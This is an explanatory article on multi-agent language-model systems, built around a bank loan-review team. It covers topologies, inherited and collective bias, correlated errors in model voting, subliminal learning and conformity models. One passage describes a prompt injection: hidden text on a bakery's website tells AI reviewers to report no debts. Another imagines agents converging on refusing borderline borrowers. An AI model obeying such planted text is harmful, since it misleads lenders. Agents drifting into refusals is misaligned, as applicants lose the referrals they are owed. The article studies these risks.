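# Multi-agent language-model systems: inherited bias, security and the design of cooperation protocols

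## What a multi-agent language-model system is

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of AI agents, each running on a language model, that exchange messages or share a workspace while working on a task together. Engineers wrote multi-agent software long before language models existed, for uses such as logistics and power grids. The newer agents communicate in ordinary language and can take on tasks as loosely specified as "find out whether this company is sound". Their builders face three problems. Agents have biases from training, which interaction can enlarge or reduce. Attackers can plant text that agents pass to one another. Builders also have difficulty designing good rules for how agents should communicate, divide the work and cooperate.

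Suppose a bank gives its small-business loan applications to a team of four agents. The document agent collects the applicant's paperwork, the research agent looks the applicant up on the web, and the risk agent estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The decision agent then approves the loan, refuses it or passes it to a human loan officer. Banks already use agents for parts of this job.

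### Models, contexts and agents

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions and sometimes trillions of adjustable numbers, which its developers tune on vast collections of text. Given some text, the model computes which token (a word or part of one) is likely to come next. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce a whole page of prose.

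The context is all the text that the model has in front of it when it produces its next output: instructions, earlier conversation, documents and search results. The model works only from this text and what it learned in training. Contexts have a maximum length, and output quality can fall well before the text reaches it. As the text grows, models recall facts from it less accurately. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, attributes this partly to the model having to relate every token to every other. A text of n tokens has n² pairs, so doubling its length quadruples the number of pairs.

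A model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with instructions, a memory and tools, so that it can act as well as answer. A tool is a program, such as a web search or an email client, that the model sets off by writing a request in an agreed form. The surrounding software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write one turn of the loop like this:

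αₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(αₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ)

Here hₜ is the history, which begins with the task. The language model serves as the decision function π, which turns that history into an action αₜ. The environment E returns an observation oₜ. The symbol ⊕ means that the software appends the action and the observation to the history, and shortens the history when it no longer fits the context. For the document agent, the history might be an application form, the action a request to open a file of bank statements, and the observation forty pages of transactions. All three are in the context when the next turn starts.

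Code connects two agents in the same way, by appending text that one has produced to the other's context. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that needs to know about an order. A separate agent goes through more than 2,000 tokens of order history and returns a summary of 50 to 100 tokens, which is all that enters the support agent's context. If the summary is wrong, the support agent can detect the error only by looking up the order itself. The second model receives the message as more text alongside its instructions and everything else it has been given. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, points out that developers did not originally design or train language models to communicate with one another.

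### The four parts of an agent system

Kim and colleagues needed a precise definition to compare 260 configurations, so they describe an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents, and E is the environment they share, which for the loan team means the bank's file store, the web and the applicant's inbox. C is the topology, meaning who can send messages to whom, and Ω is the orchestration policy, the rules that direct the work. A system with one agent in A is a single-agent system, however many tools that agent has, and a system with two or more is a multi-agent system.

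The simplest topology is a chain, in which each agent hands its result to the next. Kim and colleagues study four others. In one, the independent topology, agents don't communicate with one another and send their answers only to an aggregator. The bank could have five agents each review the same loan application in full, then count their votes. In the version Kim and colleagues tested, however, the aggregator only joins the answers together, without comparing them or taking a vote.

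In a centralised topology, or hub, every message passes through an orchestrator, which is an agent or program that hands out subtasks to other agents and collects their results. The research agent would report to the orchestrator, which would forward to the risk agent whatever seemed relevant. A hub with n workers needs only n connections, but the workers depend on the orchestrator to pass on the information they need from each other.

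A decentralised topology lets every agent write to every other. The agents usually work in rounds, in which each one gives its view, receives the others' views and revises its own. The number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2, which is 6 for four agents and 499,500 for a thousand, so large teams rarely connect every agent to every other. A hybrid topology keeps the hub and adds a few direct links between agents, for instance between the research agent and the risk agent.

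The orchestration policy determines what the topology leaves open: how the agents' outputs are combined into one result, whether the orchestrator can overrule a worker, whether memory persists from one round to the next, and when to stop. Two banks could connect their agents identically and still get different decisions because only one lets the decision agent overrule the risk agent. Kim and colleagues also distinguish communication, the passing of messages, from coordination, the steering of who does what. The research agent's report on a bakery is an example of communication, while starting that agent only after the paperwork is complete is a coordination choice.

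Builders also choose how text travels between agents and how long each agent runs. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes subagents that do one bounded job for an orchestrator, return a result and shut down. It also describes longer-lived teammates that take successive tasks from a queue and keep their context from one to the next. On a message bus, agents subscribe to topics and a router delivers matching messages. With shared state, all the agents read and write one database or document, without a router. The simplest arrangement has two agents, a generator that drafts and a verifier that accepts the draft or sends it back with objections. Working systems often mix these patterns, for example by using a hub for the overall job and a shared document for one part of it.

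### One loan application, message by message

A bakery asks the bank for $60,000 to buy a second oven. A short program acts as orchestrator and calls the agents in a fixed order. Its first message puts the application form and the attached files into the document agent's context, with an instruction to check that the paperwork is complete and extract the main figures. The agent opens forty pages of bank statements, finds that last year's tax return is missing and emails the owner, who sends it the next morning. The agent then writes a half-page summary, which reports revenue of $410,000, about $21,000 a year left after costs, no missed payments and a complete file.

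The second message gives the research agent the bakery's name and address. The agent runs several searches and opens the bakery's site, a page of customer reviews and a story in a local newspaper. It reports that the bakery has been in business since 2019, that reviews are mostly good, and that the owner had a rent dispute with the landlord in 2024 that was "apparently settled".

The program now copies both reports into the risk agent's context, but not the bank statements or the newspaper story. A five-year loan would cost the bakery about $15,000 a year, so its spare cash covers the repayments 1.4 times. The risk agent writes "medium risk", gives the ratio and mentions a settled rent dispute, omitting the earlier word "apparently".

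The fourth message gives the decision agent this assessment and the bank's lending rules, which require evidence that any legal dispute is over. The decision agent therefore bypasses the program and messages the research agent directly to check for a record of the settlement. The research agent searches again, finds none and reports this, and the decision agent refers the application to a human loan officer. The direct message between the two agents makes the topology a hybrid. No single agent had the whole file in its context at any point.

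The wording of the first two messages matters a good deal, as Anthropic learned with the research feature of its Claude assistant. The feature is a deployed hub in which a lead agent plans an investigation, saves the plan to memory in case its context overflows, and creates subagents that search in parallel. The lead agent collects their findings, decides whether to send out more searches, and then passes the material to a separate agent that adds the citations. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions gave subagents tasks as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

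Older multi-agent software would have handled the bakery differently. Its programmers fixed the format of every message in advance, sometimes in a dedicated agent language. A document agent would send a record with one field for revenue and another for completeness, and the receiving program would reject a record that lacked either. The agent could not report that something was "apparently settled" unless a programmer had foreseen the need and included it in the format. Language-model agents can pass on almost anything, including a doubt, but no format check detects when a later message leaves the doubt out.

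### Why builders use several agents

Developers often should not use a multi-agent system, so they need a reason to choose one. Anthropic estimates that such a system typically uses three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. Anthropic has also seen teams spend months on elaborate designs and then find that better instructions for one agent worked as well.

One reason to use several agents is that each has limited context. The document agent can read forty pages of statements and pass on half a page, which leaves the risk agent's context free for the assessment. In Anthropic's experience, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Another reason is that agents can work in parallel, with ten agents following ten leads at once. This mainly makes the work more thorough, and the extra computation can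 make it slower than using a single agent.

Roles can also conflict, since an agent needs to be patient when writing to applicants but rigid when checking compliance. An agent with twenty or more tools often picks the wrong one, so it can help to give each role its own instructions and a short list of tools. One such role is cross-checking, in which a separate verifier tests only whether a piece of work meets the criteria, without the history of how it was produced. Anthropic warns that a verifier with vague criteria will approve everything.

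The last reason, unrelated to performance, is that agents can belong to different owners. The bakery's owner might also have an agent that assembles the paperwork and asks three banks for quotes, and no bank could merge that agent into its own system. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a new economic layer in which agents transact and coordinate faster than people can directly oversee. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) distinguishes a population of agents with a single owner from agents that belong to many people and organisations and routinely deal with each other. Advice to start with a single agent is no help in the second case because, unlike in the first, no designer chooses to have several agents.

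### How people use them in 2026

Programmers may use these systems without giving them much thought. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to the company's coding agent, suggests giving subagents side questions, such as how an existing service handles logins, so that the answers do not fill up the main agent's context.

At the large end of the scale, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent ran in its own isolated virtual machine without internet access. The agents claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database, and submitted finished pieces to a shared code repository. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 proved lemmas from an earlier formal proof, but nobody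 told them how to organise themselves beyond naming the lead and the helpers.

Agents can also work as equals. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents pursue goals such as opening merchandise shops and coordinate through a group chat, email and shared documents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that current agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with a defined input and output, but have difficulty when they deal with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

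Banks have begun to automate parts of the loan team's work. Crosman (2026), in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*, describes an agent, similar to the document agent, that gathers missing papers and verifies data for mortgage applications. *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, reports that agents at First Internet Bank of Indiana cut the compliance review of an application for a government-backed small-business loan from between eight and ten hours to less than one. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks also let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

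It is harder to tell how common teams of agents are. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). That figure covers all kinds of agents, so the share using teams of agents may be much lower.

### Where the obstacles lie in the bakery's file

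The risk agent runs on a model trained on human-written text, and it may have picked up a tendency to rate some surnames or neighbourhoods as riskier than others even when the accounts are the same. This would be an inherited bias, a systematic preference that an agent has from its training, before it interacts with any other agent. The decision agent's second opinion may not be independent. If it runs on the same model, it may well share the tendency, and whatever model it runs on, the words "medium risk" are in its context before it produces anything.

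The research agent opens pages that anyone can write. The bakery's site could contain an instruction, in white type on a white background, for AI reviewers to report that the business has no debts. The model might follow this instruction as though the bank had written it, an attack called prompt injection. The false report would then enter the risk agent's context and reach the decision agent, which can approve the loan but has never opened the web page.

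The agents lost the word "apparently" without any prejudice or attack. A protocol is a set of agreed rules for what messages agents may send, in what order, and what each message commits them to. It could have required the agents to state the source and degree of certainty of every claim. It would also have to define "medium risk" and specify which agent must answer a question and when the questions stop. These rules are easier to set when one bank writes them for all four agents. Once the bakery's owner sends an agent to negotiate the interest rate, the rules have to work between agents whose owners want different outcomes.

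## The bias each agent inherits and why voting does not remove it

If the bank doubts its risk agent's rating of the bakery, it could have five agents rate the application and take a majority vote. Voting removes many of the mistakes that differ from one agent to the next, but it does much less to correct an inherited bias, because agents with similar training tend to share it.

### Three meanings of "bias"

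Researchers use "bias" to mean three different things. The first is a statistical preference between equally good options. For example, many different metaphors for time would be acceptable, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 models included a river. No single answer is wrong, so the preference is visible only across many answers. Similarly, an agent that rates risk might write "medium" whenever the evidence fits "low" and "medium" equally well.

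"Bias" can also mean a disparity in outcomes between social groups. In *MALIBU Benchmark*, Mirza, Huang and colleagues (2025) had two models score identical answers under different identity labels, and both gave higher scores when the author was labelled as a woman. A disparity can also arise without any label. An agent that favours polished English may rate immigrants' applications lower even if it does not know where the applicants were born.

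Finally, "bias" can mean a tendency to reward features that have nothing to do with quality. Models that evaluate text, which researchers call judges, may favour the first answer or the longer one. They may also favour their own text, which is called self-preference.

### How a bias gets into an agent

Developers train a model to predict text that people have written, and the model picks up people's prejudices and clichés along with their grammar. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that comparing time to a river goes back to Heraclitus, so models that make this comparison may simply reflect human usage. Checking this would take a large set of human answers, which is now hard to collect. The researchers ran a small pilot with paid volunteers but didn't use the answers because they suspected that most came from language models.

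Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples or ratings. Often they train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will like, and adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that reward models' scores matched human ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, the language model learns to prefer it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which a model's code varied less than the code in its training data, and models fine-tuned on human preferences lost more variety. Mirza and colleagues tentatively explain the higher scores for women as the result of fine-tuning that overcorrected for prejudice.

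A model can also inherit a bias from another model, since developers use models to write training examples for others. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described one form of this, subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained something other than numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student often named the owl as its favourite animal. Their explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's outputs makes it more like the other, even on subjects unrelated to those outputs.

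Researchers still disagree about how robust this effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, student models mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the opening instruction matched the one from training and in 12.9% without an instruction, compared with 8.9% before training.

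In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) adjusted the size of the training steps separately for each size of add-on. With the smallest add-on, student models of a teacher model that preferred cats named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% when the whole model was trained on the same data. Training the whole model could also pass on the preference, but only with far more data. Calling the effect an artifact therefore seems too strong, though it is fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for a more complex belief such as "AI is superior to humans".

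Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a preference can pass from a teacher model to a different student model, but weakly. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's favourite animal than every student in a control group, and the median rise in that animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in their initial weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students exceeded every control student, and the median rise was 0.8 points.

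Ordinary prose seems to transmit preferences between different models better than numbers do. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which a teacher model with a preference answered everyday questions, and filters removed every answer that referred to the thing it preferred. Student models from other families still acquired the preference. Later work found subtle traces of it in the text, and readers could often identify them. But according to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), none of the defences in the original experiment could reliably detect the bias. Two agents from different companies could therefore share a preference that both got from a third company's model. We do not know how much of the similarity between commercial models arises this way, because their developers keep the training data secret.

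### What a majority vote can remove

Suppose each agent makes the wrong decision on 20% of applications, and the agents' errors are independent. A majority vote of three agents is wrong when exactly two err (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096) or all three err (0.2³ = 0.008), so its error rate is 10.4%. With five agents the rate falls to 5.8%, and it approaches zero as more are added. This is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which requires that voters be independent and right more often than not.

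Now suppose that in 60% of cases the agents are all right or all wrong together, perhaps because they run on the same model and misread the same tax form in the same way. A vote changes nothing in those cases, so the group is still wrong in 20% of them. If errors are independent in the other 40% of cases, three agents voting err at a rate of 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10.4%, or 16.2%. Adding more agents cannot bring the rate below 0.6 × 20% = 12%.

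| Number of agents | Error rate if independent | Error rate if 60% of cases are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 14.3% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 12.8% |
| No limit | 0% | 12% |

Voting can make a bias worse even when the agents err independently. If each agent has a 60% chance of rating the risk too high for a sound business in one neighbourhood, a majority vote of three agents will rate it too high 64.8% of the time, and a vote of five 68.3%. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem: when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The bank's overall error rate could fall while those applicants did worse.

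### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. In a set of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to any reader.

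Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this overlap does to a vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. (In the invented loan example φ is 0.6, so the overlap there is larger than the one Kohli measured.)

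A panel of nine model judges was right on 72.0% of the questions, while the best single model scored 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy across four sets of questions.

Some of these questions are ambiguous, so a shared "error" may be a reasonable reading that most people didn't choose. But even on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. Panels of people did better. Kohli estimates that ten human answers were worth roughly four to six votes.

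The evidence on open-ended writing is weaker. Jiang and colleagues scored how similar answers were in meaning and found averages of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. Schaeffer and colleagues object that answers to the same question will always resemble each other more than answers to unrelated questions. In their test, answers to the same question that gave different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The original study's pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remained. Without human answers for comparison, nobody can tell whether the models are unusually alike.

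Dependence is greatest when every agent runs on the same model. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models all fail on the same input. The bakery's owner could face a milder form of this when applying to several banks. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers that used language models to rank the same job applicants, with each employer inviting the top quarter to interview. With 20 employers and a variety of models, about 20% of applicants received no invitation. If the rankings had been random and independent, 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the difference may not all be error.

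### When a model judges its own work

A second agent that checks the first one's work may have the same blind spots. In tests by Kim, Garg and colleagues, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. The overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

Self-preference would be a further problem. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests that judges give higher scores to text that closely matches their own word choice. But a good model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better, and a judge that can't tell which answer is better may pick its own for no particular reason. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg et al., 2026) repeated four well-known studies and found that judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference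 on average.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) controlled for answer quality by comparing only answers that two other models had scored nearly equally. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how often a judge chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted how often it chose the same answer both times when both answers came from other models. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own text, nine favoured other models' text and three showed almost no preference. Stronger models were not reliably less biased. Having the judge compare the answers separately on accuracy, clarity and three other qualities reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

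Models can favour work labelled as their own even when the text does not reveal who wrote it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models chose story elements from a fixed list, so that writing style could not reveal which model had made each selection. Without labels, self-preference vanished once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that used only two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings. The researchers then labelled each set of choices as either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, sometimes falsely. On a seven-point scale, selections averaged about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, regardless of who had made them. The bank could easily avoid this effect by removing the author's name from an assessment before another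 agent reviews it.

### How much independence different models restore

The bank could instead use a heterogeneous team, whose agents run on different models. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, gives some support for this. Its panel had 21 judges, each combining one of several models with one of several prompts. The correlation between errors was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. By Kohli's formula, an unlimited panel from one family would be worth about 1.9 independent votes, and one in which every judge came from a different family about 2.9. The actual panel was worth about 2.6, and it was more accurate than any of its members.

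Kohli found a much smaller benefit. Judges from different families had an average correlation of 0.389, compared with about 0.44 for judges from the same family, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. The value of mixing vendors evidently depends on the task, so a bank would have to measure it on its own past applications. Mixing can also reduce accuracy. In the job-market simulation, employers as a group hired the best candidates when they used the latest models, which were more accurate than a random mix but made more similar errors.

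Changing the instructions has less effect. Rewording the prompt left Kohli's panel at about 2.2 votes, and telling the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with metaphors. When they told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, though the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

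Giving agents different data and tools may help more, but these experiments don't test this because every model in a panel judged the same material. An agent that reads the bakery's bank statements and another that checks court records can make different mistakes even if they run on the same model. A short program that recalculates the repayment ratio would not share the model's biases, but it would repeat any error in the document agent's figures.

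## How a group of agents settles on a shared preference

Agents that vote separately can share a preference only if they already had it or got it from material they all read. Agents that exchange messages can also develop one together. Suppose a bank runs 24 copies of a credit-risk agent, which often pass files to each other. The labels "medium" and "moderate" would serve equally well for a borderline borrower. After a few hundred exchanges, all 24 may use "moderate", although each copy used the two labels equally often when tested alone. That would be harmless, but the bank would object if the agents settled in the same way on refusing borderline borrowers instead of referring them to a loan officer.

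A collective bias is a systematic preference in the group's output, whether or not individual agents show it. Much of the research on how collective bias arises is about conformity, an agent's tendency to shift its answer towards those other agents have given.

### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

The naming game is an established model of how a population comes to share a word when nobody is in charge. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports an experiment in which 24 agents played it with a pool of ten letters as the "names". At each step, a program picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent's context listed its last five encounters, with both players' choices and the points.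 The instructions described a two-player game and did not mention a population, so the agents had no incentive to seek group-wide agreement.

The researchers ran the game with four models: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 from Meta, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, the group settled on a single letter. Groups using three of the models did so within about 15 rounds, while Llama 2 groups took longer. Groups of 200 agents also converged, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet.

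Some letters won much more often than others, although each should have won about equally often if they were interchangeable. The most frequent winners also differed from model to model. Inherited bias explains part of this. Given the whole alphabet, Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly chose A before interacting with each other, and their groups settled on A. But with the ten-letter pool, which left out A, groups of Claude or Llama 2 agents still settled on some letters more often than others, even though neither model showed a measurable individual preference.

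The effect is easiest to see with only two letters, Q and M. The researchers first recorded thousands of choices by agents with an empty memory, then ran 40 groups for each model.

| Model | Agents choosing M with no memory | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

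None of the percentages in the middle column differs significantly from 50%. Llama 3 agents chose M slightly less than half the time on their own, yet every group of them settled on it. The result for Claude is much weaker, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would be at least that lopsided about 8% of the time. The effect also depends on the options. Llama 3 groups chose X over Y and "Alice" over "Bob" in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24.

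### How neutral agents produce a biased group

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the preference to a Llama 3.1 agent's first few encounters. After a match, the agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time. After a mismatch, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. This rule is the same for Q and M, so agents still chose each letter about half the time in their second encounter.

The preference for M appeared on the third encounter. Agents that had played M and then Q, and failed both times because their partners played the other letter, switched back to M 84.8% of the time. Agents that had played Q and then M, and failed both times for the same reason, switched back to Q only 45.1% of the time and otherwise stayed with M. The two histories differ only in that the letters are swapped, so agents that treated the letters as interchangeable would have switched equally often in both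 cases. Across the eight most likely histories, agents chose M 56.3% of the time.

From then on, M's lead reinforces itself. An agent that plays M is now slightly more likely to meet another agent playing M. A match makes it play M again, so its next partner also encounters M. Testing a single agent with an empty memory cannot detect this kind of bias, because the agent shows it only in response to certain histories.

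It is unknown why Llama 3.1 responds unevenly to the two letters, but fine-tuning cannot fully explain it. The researchers repeated the test on the model before Meta had fine-tuned it to follow instructions, using two random strings for which it had no initial preference. By the second encounter, it already favoured one of them, at 63.0%.

### Were the agents repeating what they had read?

The agent read a description of a game between Player 1 and Player 2 and had to say which letter Player 1 should pick. The program then used the answer as the agent's own move, although the instructions had not addressed the agent as a player. An agent acting on a bank's instructions, with real consequences, might respond to its history differently.

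Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise the broader objection that the agents may have reproduced published findings about coordination games instead of developing a convention of their own. They showed the rules of the game to 14 models and asked whether the set-up was familiar. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice, and many also predicted that the players would converge.

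In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that the models had described a game between two players. When they asked several models whether they faced one player or a population, every answer was one player. Advice for two players doesn't explain how a group of 24 reaches agreement, because if each pair kept the first letter that worked, different pairs would keep different letters and the group would stay divided.

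The objection somewhat weakens the claim that the convention arose spontaneously, because the agents' habit of repeating a success may well come from textbooks. Textbooks do not explain the collective bias, however, since none recommends M over Q. The origin of the habit also matters little to someone who deploys the agents if the group settles on a preference either way.

### Large groups are more predictable

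An agent with two options and a memory of five encounters can have only 1,365 different histories. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely a model was to choose each option after each history, which let them simulate groups of any size without calling the model again. They did this for four models and eleven pairs of words, many of which refer to social groups.

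Interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed the agents' initial preference, and sometimes created one where there had been none. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". For "her" and "his", agents on all four models began with nearly the same preference, but Qwen groups and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o groups and Llama groups settled on "his". Testing single agents therefore does not reliably predict even the direction of a group's bias.

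Chance strongly influences small groups, because whichever word gets an early lead tends to win. In larger groups, these accidents average out and the agents' uneven responses decide the outcome. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and then 100% as the groups grew. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents for one pair of words on Llama to about 10,000 for one pair on Qwen. A bank that ran a pilot with five agents could see mixed results and conclude that there was no bias, then find that a thousand of the same agents made the same choice every time.

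### A formula for conformity

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains collective bias with a spin model. Physicists developed these models to describe how the atoms in a magnet line up with one another, and social scientists later applied them to opinions. The standard version for a choice between two options is:

m(t+1) = tanh[β(J·m(t) + h)]

Here m(t) is the group's average position in round t. It is +1 if every agent chooses option A, −1 if every agent chooses option B, and 0 if the group is evenly split. J is the strength of conformity, or how much the others' choices pull on each agent. The lean h is the agent's own preference for A, which is zero for a neutral agent. β is the inverse of noise, so agents nearly always follow the combined pull of J·m and h when β is high, and often choose at random when it is low. The function tanh turns any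 number into one between −1 and +1, leaving small numbers almost unchanged and flattening out for large ones.

Suppose that five risk agents, or five thousand, start evenly split (m = 0) between refusing borderline borrowers and referring them. Let J = 1, and give each agent a slight lean towards refusal, h = 0.05. The formula then gives these values for m:

| Round | β = 2 (little noise) | β = 0.5 (much noise) |
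|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.291 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 0.592 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.858 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.948 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.964 | 0.049 |

With little noise, about 98% of the agents choose refusal by the sixth round. Without conformity (J = 0), the same lean would have led only 55% to choose it. With a lot of noise, the group's average stays near 0.05, so about 52.5% choose refusal.

The two cases differ in whether βJ is above or below 1. While m is small, tanh barely changes its input, so m(t+1) is roughly βJ·m(t) + βh. If βJ is 2, the imbalance roughly doubles each round until tanh flattens out. If βJ is 0.5, each round halves the existing imbalance while the lean adds βh, and the two effects balance at βh/(1 − βJ), or 0.05. Physicists call the change at βJ = 1 a phase transition.

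The formula also implies that a group's history can outweigh its lean. If β = 2 and all the agents begin by referring borderline borrowers (m = −1), the group stays near m = −0.95, even though each agent leans slightly towards refusal.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found this curve in language models before Okawa did, in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024). They showed each agent which of two arbitrary letters every other agent had chosen. For nine of ten models, the probability of choosing a letter followed a tanh curve of the same kind, with the same threshold. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, went somewhat against small majorities.

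### Why small groups blur the threshold

A sharp threshold exists only in a very large group. In a group of five, one agent changing its choice moves m by 0.4, which is eight times the lean in the example. The first round may go three to two for referral by chance, and conformity may then lead the whole group to choose it. A noisy group of five may also become unanimous by chance. Okawa adds a random term to the formula, of size roughly 1/√N for N agents when everyone reads everyone else. That is about 0.3 for 11 agents and 0.03 for 1,000. In groups of ordinary size, the chance of a biased consensus therefore rises gradually as noise falls, without a jump at βJ = 1.

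Okawa's version for language models also assumes that every additional agent in view adds to the pressure, so larger groups pass the threshold more easily. De Marzo and colleagues found the opposite for most of their models. The majority had less influence as the list of other agents' choices got longer, and agreement became practically unattainable above about 30 agents for Llama 3 and 80 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo could reach agreement in groups of about 1,000. These findings are compatible with the naming-game result that larger groups are more predictable, because agents in that game meet one partner at a time and never read a long list.

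The formula treats every agent as an average one. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) argues that the resulting error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N when all agents respond to the same group-wide signal, but may not shrink when each responds to its own neighbours. The formula therefore suits a debate in which every agent reads all the others better than the bakery's loan team, where each agent reads only what the program passes on.

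### Investment advice and judging

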